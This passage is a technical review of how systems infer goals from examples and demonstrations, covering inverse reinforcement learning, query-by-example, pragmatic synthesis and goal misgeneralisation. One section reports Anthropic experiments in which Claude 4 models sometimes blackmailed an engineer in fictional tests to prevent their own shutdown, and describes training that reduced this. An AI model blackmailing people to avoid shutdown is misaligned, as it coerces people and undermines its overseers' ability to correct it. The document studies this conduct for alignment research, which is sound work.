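Hwang and colleagues tested this on the simulated coffee task. They sampled 40 of the 242 possible preferences for training and 30 for testing, and paired each demonstration with an instruction based on the preference behind it. They measured how often a learned reward function picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL outperformed earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations by up to 15 per cent, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The gentler form of masking was important because deleting the irrelevant numbers worked poorly when the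 masks came from the language model, and the problem grew with more demonstrations.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If someone only says "Stay away", a second model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76 per cent of the time. The demonstration helps clarify the instruction, which is then used to determine which parts of the demonstration matter.

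Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding a real robot arm by hand. Hwang and colleagues then used each learned reward function to choose among recorded paths for preferences not seen in training. With masks from the language model, regret was 45 per cent lower than with the earlier method. With perfect masks it was 59 per cent lower, so errors in the masks noticeably increased regret. Even when instructions were clear, about a fifth of the numbers marked as relevant were not. The task was also fairly simple, and the demonstrators were experts carrying out assigned preferences. A customer who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also want the mug kept level but think it too obvious to mention. A robot that interpreted the instruction accurately would then still disregard the mug.

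### Priors from other tasks and other people

A system can also learn its prior from past cases. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on many tasks with known rewards. For each task, the network learns to use recorded behaviour to predict the true rewards of a set of labelled states. Given behaviour from a new task, it predicts the reward of any state. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average reward under the posterior, which Ramachandran and Amir recommend. The network learns both the prior and the model of the demonstrator from the training tasks, so nobody has to write them down.

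The behaviour doesn't even have to be an attempt at the task. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for policies trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In other tests, the demonstrations showed the arm reaching for a point offset from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. The inferred rewards still led to nearly optimal policies as long as the goal could be worked out from the point the arm reached for.

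This is a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and chooses the worst actions for getting it. Labelled tasks help distinguish the two by showing which goals go with which behaviour. But someone has to know the true rewards in those tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues took them from a simulator, and used up to 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, performance on the pick-and-carry task fell from 78 per cent to 2 per cent for the hardest kind of demonstration. When the labels didn't cover every region the robot might explore, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot exploited these errors.

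Other methods don't need reward labels. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) learns from demonstrations of many related tasks, such as cleaning rooms with different furniture, then infers the reward for a new task from a few demonstrations. Pooling people instead of tasks has its own risk. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) warns that a single reward function fitted to a mixed group is an average that "represents nobody". If half the users want the robot close and half want it far away, the averaged reward function favors neither. The paper's method sorts demonstrators into types, each with its own reward function, and lets the number of types grow with the data.

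### When the objective uses a missing feature

All of these methods divide their probability among the candidates they have. If the true objective isn't among them, the probabilities still add up to 1, and a wrong candidate can get a probability close to 1.

Suppose the person with the coffee likes the robot to stay close, but cares even more about a notebook on the table, and the robot has no feature for notebooks. Five times, the demonstrator steers around the notebook, which takes the arm one unit further from the person than the direct path and changes nothing else that the robot measures. At β = 2, the probability of taking the detour is about 0.12 for someone who likes closeness and has no other concern, 0.5 for someone who is indifferent to closeness, and 0.88 for someone who dislikes it. With equal priors, five detours favour "dislikes closeness" over "indifferent" by 17 to 1, and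 over "likes closeness" by 22,000 to 1. The robot infers the wrong sign for a feature it could measure perfectly well, and further demonstrations of this kind make it more confident.

SQuID had a similar gap. It could not express "more than ten Russian films released after 2010", so it returned a list with too many actors. A user can notice the extra names, but someone watching the robot keep its distance may not guess that it wrongly took a notebook as a sign that someone dislikes company.

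Learning from raw states or pixels avoids having to choose features in advance. But Hwang and colleagues point out that such methods need many demonstrations, because they pick up accidental patterns when they have few.

The noise in the model can also hide a missing feature. Kang notes that the standard choice model has two interpretations that are impossible to distinguish using behavioural data, however much is collected. Machine learning researchers assume that the demonstrator deliberately keeps some randomness in their choices. Econometricians assume that the demonstrator always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Under the econometric interpretation, an occasional odd detour is evidence of a preference that the system cannot represent.

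### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. Let g be the way the person really turns a reward function into behaviour, and f the way the system assumes they do. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function r̂ for which

f(r̂) = g(true reward)

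The error is harmless if r̂ is always equivalent to the true reward for the purpose at hand, for example because both have the same best policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens only when the person behaves exactly as the assumed demonstrator would under some equivalent reward.

A wrong estimate of the noise level passes this test, because behaviour in the soft-optimal model depends only on the noise factor multiplied by the reward. If the person is half as reliable as the system assumes, the system infers rewards half as large, and the best policy stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point, provided the rescaled reward is still within the range the system considers. It also shows that a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective does limited damage, because the learned reward carries over to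 new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does.

Systematic errors, however, can mislead the system. Suppose the route over the laptop carries no penalty on the first step and a penalty of 5 on the second, while the detour carries a penalty of 1 on the first step and none afterward. A person who looks only one step ahead goes over the laptop. A system that assumes the person plans ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9, infers that the second step's penalty is at most about 1.1, since otherwise the person would have taken the detour. It underestimates that penalty by a factor of more than four, and even a thousand more demonstrations would not change its estimate.

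According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of the theory, a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The standard noisy model still identifies the best policies if people take the best action more often than any other, but the short-sighted person above doesn't. They also cite a proof that, when actions vary continuously, as a robot arm's do, an arbitrarily small error in the model can in the worst case cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports more encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models caused large errors but better models reduced them.

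Some versions of IRL model particular failings, such as discounting the future inconsistently, avoiding risk or holding false beliefs about one's surroundings. Each corrects for one failing, but real people combine many, and Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model will ever be free of error. Even the assumption that people behave consistently over time is doubtful. Ramachandran and Amir assume an expert with a fixed policy who isn't experimenting, and according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), later work on imperfect demonstrators also treats the policy as fixed. Someone guiding a robot arm for the first time will probably improve over the first ten attempts, but a system that assumes a fixed policy gives the clumsy first path as much weight as the tenth.

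### When the principal is unlike the people behind the prior

A prior based on other people's goals is fairly easy to correct. Suppose 99 in 100 past users liked the robot to stay close, and a new user dislikes it. At β = 2, each time the new user chooses a path one unit further away, the odds that they dislike it rise by a factor of 7.4, so it takes three such choices to overcome the prior. But no number of demonstrations will help if the prior gives the user's preference zero probability, perhaps because no past user had it.

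A model of behaviour learned from other people is harder to correct. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee holds only if new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training data. If a network were trained entirely on people who reach for the mirror image of their goal, a new user who reached straight for the cup would send the robot to the opposite side of the table, and reaching again would only strengthen the wrong inference. QBE has the same weakness in principle, since SQuID's likelihood assumes that users pick their examples at random. With demonstrations, one way to detect the problem is to give the new user a few tasks with known goals, such as reaching for a marked cup, and check whether the system infers them correctly.

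## Does it matter how the examples were chosen, and whether they are explained?

The size principle, by which smaller sets gain on larger ones with every example, assumes that users pick examples at random from the set they want. Someone who types "Dan Suciu, Sam Madden" may instead have looked for two names that would make the request clear, or gone down a list of conference speakers and stopped at the first two who fitted. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three assumptions about where examples come from:

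- **Weak sampling:** someone picks items without regard to the concept, then labels each one as in or out.
- **Strong sampling:** someone draws items at random from the wanted set.
- **Pedagogical sampling:** a teacher who knows the concept picks items that will help a learner infer it.

### The same two examples under each assumption

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a game small enough to work out by hand. A strip has four cells, and the user has in mind an unbroken run of shaded cells. The system learns that cells 2 and 3 are shaded and has to guess the run. Four of the ten possible runs fit: 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. Suppose all four are equally plausible beforehand.

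Under weak sampling, someone picks two cells at random and the user says whether each is shaded. The chance of picking cells 2 and 3 is one in six whatever the run is, so the four runs remain equally probable. Under strong sampling, the user picks two of the shaded cells at random. A user with the run 2–3 in mind must pick cells 2 and 3, but a user with 1–3 in mind would pick them a third of the time, and a user with 1–4 in mind a sixth of the time. A perfect teacher picks the pair that leaves the fewest alternatives. They would mark cells 1 and 4 for the run 1–4 and cells 1 and 3 for the run 1–3, so they would mark cells 2 and 3 only for the run 2–3.

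Real teachers are less careful. In the model of Shafto and colleagues, a teacher chooses examples with a probability proportional to

P(concept | examples)^α

which is the probability that the learner will infer the right concept, raised to the power α. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random from whatever is true of the concept, and as α grows they settle on the best examples. The table includes a teacher with α = 1, whose learner at first treats all fitting runs alike.

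| Shaded run | Weak sampling | Strong sampling | Imperfect teacher | Perfect teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 25% | 55% | 65% | 100% |
| 1–3 | 25% | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| 2–4 | 25% | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| 1–4 | 25% | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| Chance that cell 4 is shaded | 50% | 27% | 20% | 0% |

These figures apply when the user can only mark shaded cells. In Pu and colleagues' version, users can also mark cells as empty, and the probability of 2–3 falls to 31 per cent, just ahead of 1–3 at 28 per cent. After marking cell 2 as shaded, a user who wants the run 2–3 would do better to mark cell 1 as empty, which leaves three possible runs, than to mark cell 3 as shaded, which leaves four. The meaning of an example therefore depends on which other examples the user could have given.

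The same assumptions matter for queries. If users pick names without regard to the query and then only check that they qualify, the factor ψⁿ drops out of SQuID's rule and no number of names can justify a filter. If users act as teachers, two names from data management are stronger evidence for a data management filter than under random sampling, because someone who wanted all academics would probably have included a roboticist. SQuID's tight bounds also make more sense if users are teachers, since an age range that stops exactly at the examples is right when the user deliberately named the youngest and the oldest.

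### Do people teach when they give examples?

Shafto and colleagues tested this by having 73 students play a game about rectangles on a board. Eighteen saw a rectangle and chose points to help a learner work out where it was. When they gave two points, most of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners (87 per cent, after adjusting for area), and nearly all the points outside it were close to its edge. Other students drew the rectangle they thought the points described. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, unlike those who had picked the points themselves and only learned whether each was inside.

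So people can teach and recognise teaching when the situation calls for it. But these students knew they were playing a teaching game, and could easily see which other rectangles a learner might consider. A person who names three funny actors may not notice that all three are men, let alone that a database stores their sex.

### Asking why the user chose an example

In programming by example, the output can't favour one fitting program over another, but the user also chose which input to show. Pu and colleagues use that choice to build a "pragmatic" synthesiser, named after the branch of linguistics that studies how people infer more from an utterance than its literal meaning. It has three parts:

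1. A literal listener gives every program that fits the examples the same probability.
2. A model of the speaker gives examples in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then pick the right program.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that model, and so favours programs for which a speaker would have chosen these examples.

The second-to-last column of the table above comes from the same three steps. These steps don't require data about how real users behave, but the designer still has to list the possible programs and examples.

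Pu and colleagues had 48 people use a literal and a pragmatic version of the system, each shown on screen as a robot. People had to get each robot to reproduce ten coloured patterns, out of 17,976 possible ones, by placing a few symbols on a seven-by-seven grid. After each symbol, the robot showed its best guess. People needed on average 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77 per cent found it easier to use. Several reported that they could show the pragmatic robot the size of a pattern by marking opposite corners, whereas with the literal robot they also had to mark blank cells around the outside.

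A listener with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols did nearly as well as the pragmatic listener. A simulated speaker needed 3.8 symbols on average with this listener and 3.3 with the pragmatic one. The simulated speaker also behaved exactly as the pragmatic listener was built to assume, which gave that listener an advantage.

The calculation compares every program with every example, which is impossible for realistic languages. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoid this by doing the reasoning during training. Their programs are regular expressions, which are patterns that a string either matches or doesn't. If a user gives "ab" as a match, the wanted pattern might be "some a's, then any number of b's", or it might also allow a "c" at the end. A user who wanted the optional "c" would probably have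 included one in the example.

Their method trains two neural networks together. For a given pattern, one network proposes examples and the other proposes rival patterns that fit the examples chosen so far. The method keeps the example that best separates the given pattern from this small sample of rivals, and repeats this process until it has a full set of examples. Both networks then train on the results, and the next round uses the improved networks.

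Eleven people tested the synthesisers on 340 patterns in total, giving up to ten examples for each. The results were as follows:

| Training examples | Correct pattern found within ten examples |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.4% |
| Random, then human-written examples for 400 patterns | 58.7% |
| Random, then generated pragmatic examples | 66.1% |

Generated examples did much better than random ones. Their lead over human-written examples is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that the two worked about equally well. Generating examples also took much less human effort, since the method needed human-written examples for only 40 patterns, to decide which round's network to keep.

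### Demonstrations that are meant to teach

People may choose different examples when they are trying to teach. In Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing* (2016), participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth ten points. The tiles on the way came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that a learner would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. These participants more often visited several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. The loops make little sense as an efficient route, but they make it clear that the tiles are safe. Ho and colleagues found that even standard IRL algorithms, which assume that people are only doing the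 task, learned better from these demonstrations.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the person a reason to teach it. It also means that a robot that infers that someone wants coffee should fetch it for them rather than want coffee itself.

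One of their examples shows why an expert's ordinary behaviour may not be the best lesson. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that uses standard IRL and starts with all values of θ equally likely would infer only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person instead made one of each, the robot would infer that they value the two equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in the demonstration and gains 3.2 afterwards. Teaching the robot this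 way leaves the person better off whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

A robot that expected such teaching could learn even more. When it saw the person make two paperclips, it could rule out values of θ just above one half, because a person with those preferences would have made one of each. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an expert's path showed the robot little beyond where the highest reward was, while an instructive path also passed through another area of high reward.

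Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation, since the best action for each player depends on how the other will interpret or use it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person got more of what they wanted.

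### What happens if the person isn't teaching?

These gains depend on the person choosing examples in order to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching takes each route half the time, but a teacher always crosses the grass to show the robot that it can.

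The robot now sees someone take the pavement. If it starts from even odds, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes the person is ordinary, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person leaves the robot less certain than it should be, and a second demonstration would help. The opposite mistake makes it certain that the grass is forbidden, when the person just happened to take the pavement.

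Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less costly one. Call a robot "literal" if it assumes ordinary behaviour and "pragmatic" if it assumes teaching. In any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows:

teacher with pragmatic robot ≥ teacher with literal robot ≥ ordinary person with literal robot ≥ ordinary person with pragmatic robot

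Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, so a literal robot can't do better with a teacher. A teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does. The literal robot is the best possible partner for an ordinary person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

The pragmatic robot may still do better on average if nearly everyone teaches. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 real people in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. As expected, the pragmatic robot inferred the reward function less accurately than the literal one from ordinary demonstrations. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model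 exactly.

Part of the reason is that the teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

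A more accurate model of people may not help, because a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals, as Milli and Dragan show. Suppose that only people who like grass walk in loops on it. A model that badly underestimates how often they do so will predict poorly, but a robot using it will still correctly infer from every loop that the person likes grass. The accuracy of inference depends on how well the model handles behaviour that could come from several goals.

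Feedback is one likely reason people did so well with the pragmatic synthesisers, even though the proof also covers queries and programs. Users of those systems saw a guess after every example, could correct it with the next one, and had time to learn how the system interpreted their choices. The demonstrators on the grid had no such feedback. A pragmatic QBE system would probably be safer if it showed its results after each name, and a robot would be safer if it showed its plan before acting on it.

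### Marking why a row is an example

A system can let users explain why they chose an example instead of inferring the reason. Deutch and Gilad built QPlain, a QBE system in which users explain each example by dragging in the database rows that make it an example. Database researchers use the term "provenance" for such a record of where a result came from.

In their opening example, a traveller wants to visit five South American countries, with Bolivia third and Argentina fourth. The database lists pairs of countries with a border crossing. The traveller gives two pairs of end-points, Argentina–Brazil and Peru–Paraguay. Both pairs also appear as crossings in this made-up list, so a query that simply returns the whole list fits too. The traveller then adds the crossings that make up each trip:

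- Argentina–Brazil, Brazil–Bolivia, Bolivia–Argentina, Argentina–Brazil
- Peru–Colombia, Colombia–Bolivia, Bolivia–Argentina, Argentina–Paraguay

The query for the whole list no longer fits, because it uses one crossing per answer and these trips use four. The system lines up the two explanations, keeps Bolivia and Argentina where they appear in both, and replaces the other countries with variables, which produces the query the traveller had in mind.

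Fifteen people tried QPlain on a film database, each doing seven set tasks and some of their own choosing, for a total of 120 tasks. They were able to give examples and explanations for 111 of them, never using more than four examples. QPlain inferred exactly the right query for 98 of these. For the other 13 it inferred a query that was too narrow, for instance because all the actors in the examples were men. One task was to find actors who appeared in all three *Lord of the Rings* films. The actors' names alone can't distinguish this from a query for the cast of just one of the films, but the rows that link each actor to the three films can.

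Deutch and Gilad did not report how the same people would have done without explanations, so these results don't show how much the explanations helped. The results do suggest that a few explained rows are often enough to identify a query that joins several tables, where a few unexplained rows would leave many possible queries.

Explanations leave some ambiguity, because a user marks whole rows rather than the relevant values. An actor's row, for example, also contains the actor's sex. In a test on 11 more complex queries with randomly chosen examples, QPlain needed between 2 and 19 examples for ten of them and 234 for the other. The database for that query had two status columns that nearly always agreed, so QPlain kept their agreement as a condition until it saw an example in which they differed. The size principle was already liable to pick up coincidences of this kind.

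Giving full explanations is also a lot of work. A follow-up paper, *Towards Inferring Queries from Simple and Partial Provenance Examples* (Gilad and Moskovitch, 2020), lets users type a few relevant values instead. Someone who wants database conferences and the Tel Aviv University authors who published in them might give "SIGMOD, Alice" as an example, and add "Tel Aviv University", the title of Alice's paper and "Databases". The system finds the rows that best match these values and fills in the missing rows that link them, such as the one that connects Alice to the paper. Infinitely many queries may still fit, so the system chooses one with as few joins as possible. It therefore needs a prior in favour of simple queries even after the user has explained the examples. The paper presents the method as work in progress, with promising first results.

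### Teaching a language model the reasons

Developers also train language models on demonstrations, which are written examples of how an assistant should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on whether including reasons with the examples helps. Earlier tests had placed Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the models could blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown, and they sometimes did.

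The most direct experiment kept the kind of situation the same and changed the responses. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour over three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant still did nothing wrong, but more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

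A very different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant had nothing to gain and no action to take. The reasons in the advice were essential. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

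On a separate, broader audit, the model trained on advice also showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the models trained on dilemmas like the tests. Reasons alone can't explain this, because the large set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasons. The advice covered situations further from the tests, which may have made it harder for the model to learn a rule that applied only to blackmail and sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

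They also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This training is closer to describing the wanted query in words than to explaining an example.

The experiment with test-like dilemmas is the closest parallel to QPlain. In both, the examples alone fit a narrow or accidental rule just as well as the intended one, and reasons attached to the examples favour the intended rule. The rules "don't blackmail an engineer in a story like this" and "don't coerce people to get your way" lead to the same action in the training cases, just as two queries can return the same actors.

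The mechanisms are very different, though. An explanation in QPlain eliminates every query that doesn't use the marked rows, and the user can read the query that remains. Training on reasons gives the model more text to learn from, but there is no list of candidate objectives to narrow down. A model could learn to give good reasons without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence against this, since models that answered open-ended questions more in line with the constitution also blackmailed less. But their models still answered differently depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

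The reasons also depend more on shared understanding than the examples do. QPlain and its user look at the same tables, so a marked row means the same thing to both, but a word such as "coercion" may not. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports an experiment with human teachers and learners who did not always perceive the same things. The mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. This supports giving a system both examples and reasons, and testing what it has learned on cases that appear in neither.

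## Which reading do trained networks and language models adopt when examples are ambiguous?

A QBE system given three names that fit eight queries can list the queries, score them and pick one. A neural network keeps no such list, but it produces an output for every new input, so it follows one reading of its training examples, or a blend of several, even when the examples don't favour that reading over others. The network's architecture, earlier training and data together act as an implicit prior.

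Researchers can still measure this implicit prior by training or prompting a network with examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In training, going to the yellow thing and going to the line had earned the same reward, so the rewards can't explain why the agent followed colour.

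### The agent that ran past the coin

The same paper contains the standard case of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent scores badly in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. Getting stuck or acting incompetently is a different kind of failure.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

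The designers had written the correct reward function into the game, so nobody had to infer it. The ambiguity came from the levels, on which "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same score. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped, as with the film database in which everyone with more than 40 comedies was American. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's "experimental unidentifiability", ambiguity that a suitable new environment can resolve.

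The raw score can look like partial success even when an agent ignores the coin, because the agent will sometimes run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training levels do help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese in its top right corner, however, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore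 differs from task to task, and designers may not know it in advance.

One agent can learn two wrong readings at once. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned "go to the wall" and the actor had learned "go right", which fitted the training levels equally well.

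Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to test whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path is for agents with various goals and for simple policies with none. In a small grid world, they simulated a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered randomly elsewhere. The method is in effect IRL with the trained agent as the demonstrator, so it also needs a prior over goals. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

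### Rare levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can keep the wrong goal even when some of its training levels expose the mistake. Suppose every level has a score between 0 and 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score, it may produce this agent.

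The experiments used three kinds of small maze. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of them until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training levels instead of drawing them at random. The adversary looks for levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. The researchers prove that if this training gets within some small margin of its ideal result, the agent's score will be within the same margin of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

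Real adversaries are less thorough than the ideal one in the proof. The strongest version in the experiments could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each. With it, agents learned the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one. Without those scores, the adversary has to estimate regret from the highest score the agent has achieved on a level. This failed in a maze where agents had to collect keys to open chests and could wrongly learn to hoard keys. Chests were scarce on the levels that distinguished these goals, so the agent seldom reached a high score by chance and the adversary underestimated its regret. As a result, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary random training.

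Like negative examples in QBE, the adversary finds cases that rule out a wrong candidate. But it relies on a correct reward in those cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A game provides that reward automatically, but a principal who has given three demonstrations has not scored the situations where their possible goals diverge. Even if an adversary found such a situation, someone would still have to decide which outcome was right.

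### Prompts that fit two rules

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two versions of GPT-3. In one test, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so the labels could stand for either opinion or subject. The models then had to label reviews on which these two readings disagree, such as positive reviews of restaurants.

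Both versions strongly favoured opinion. But on tasks with two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to rely on superficial cues like shared words, while the version with extra training to follow instructions relied on meaning. The extra training apparently changed the implicit prior, perhaps because it included similar tasks.

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a chosen rule. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the alternative rule (such as subject, length or punctuation) on test cases where that rule conflicted with the standard one. The figures are averages over all tasks.

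| Change to the prompt | Answers that follow the alternative rule |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Eight of the 16 examples contradict the standard rule | 51.6% |
| An instruction names the alternative rule | 54.7% |
| Label words hint at it ("short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1) | 54.9% |
| Each example comes with an explanation based on it | 64.3% |

The behaviour in the second row is far from QBE. In candidate elimination, one contradictory example removes a query for good. A Bayesian learner that expected one label in 20 to be wrong would also switch rules quickly, since eight contradictory examples would favour the alternative rule by about 17 billion to one. The model followed the alternative rule only about half the time. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task rather than by learning the rule from the examples. Explanations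 helped more than contradictory examples, which fits the earlier evidence that reasons can narrow down what an example means.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, and results already varied a lot between them. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test called AmbiBench from sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". A sentence's label might depend on whether it mentions an animal or whether it mentions an outdoor place. If the two features vary independently, the chance that both still fit the labels halves with each example after the first, falling to one in 16 after five.

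Tamkin and colleagues compared models and people with an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples single out a feature and is always right after that. Over 20 examples, the best model, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, did significantly better than the human participants but much worse than the ideal learner. People also had strong priors. When the rule was whether a sentence contained a negation, they got every answer right after two examples, even though those examples fitted another rule equally well.

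Tamkin and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) the plain version of GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six AmbiBench tasks. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model matched the model trained with human feedback and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts brought no improvement. The model trained on ambiguous prompts had apparently learned something general about using later examples to resolve ambiguities in earlier ones.

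### Do language models weigh readings as Bayesian learners do?

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, seem capable of Bayesian inference from examples. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer posteriors for common statistical models from data in the prompt, and they did about as well as standard sampling methods. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the behaviour of transformers that learned a mixture of tasks as an average of two Bayesian predictors, weighted by posterior probability. One predictor has a prior that covers only the training tasks, while the other's prior covers a wider range.

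General-purpose language models have been less consistent. Bazigaran and Sohn tested o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the number game. After one example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of five. With four examples, o1-mini matched the Bayesian model's answers about as closely as people did.

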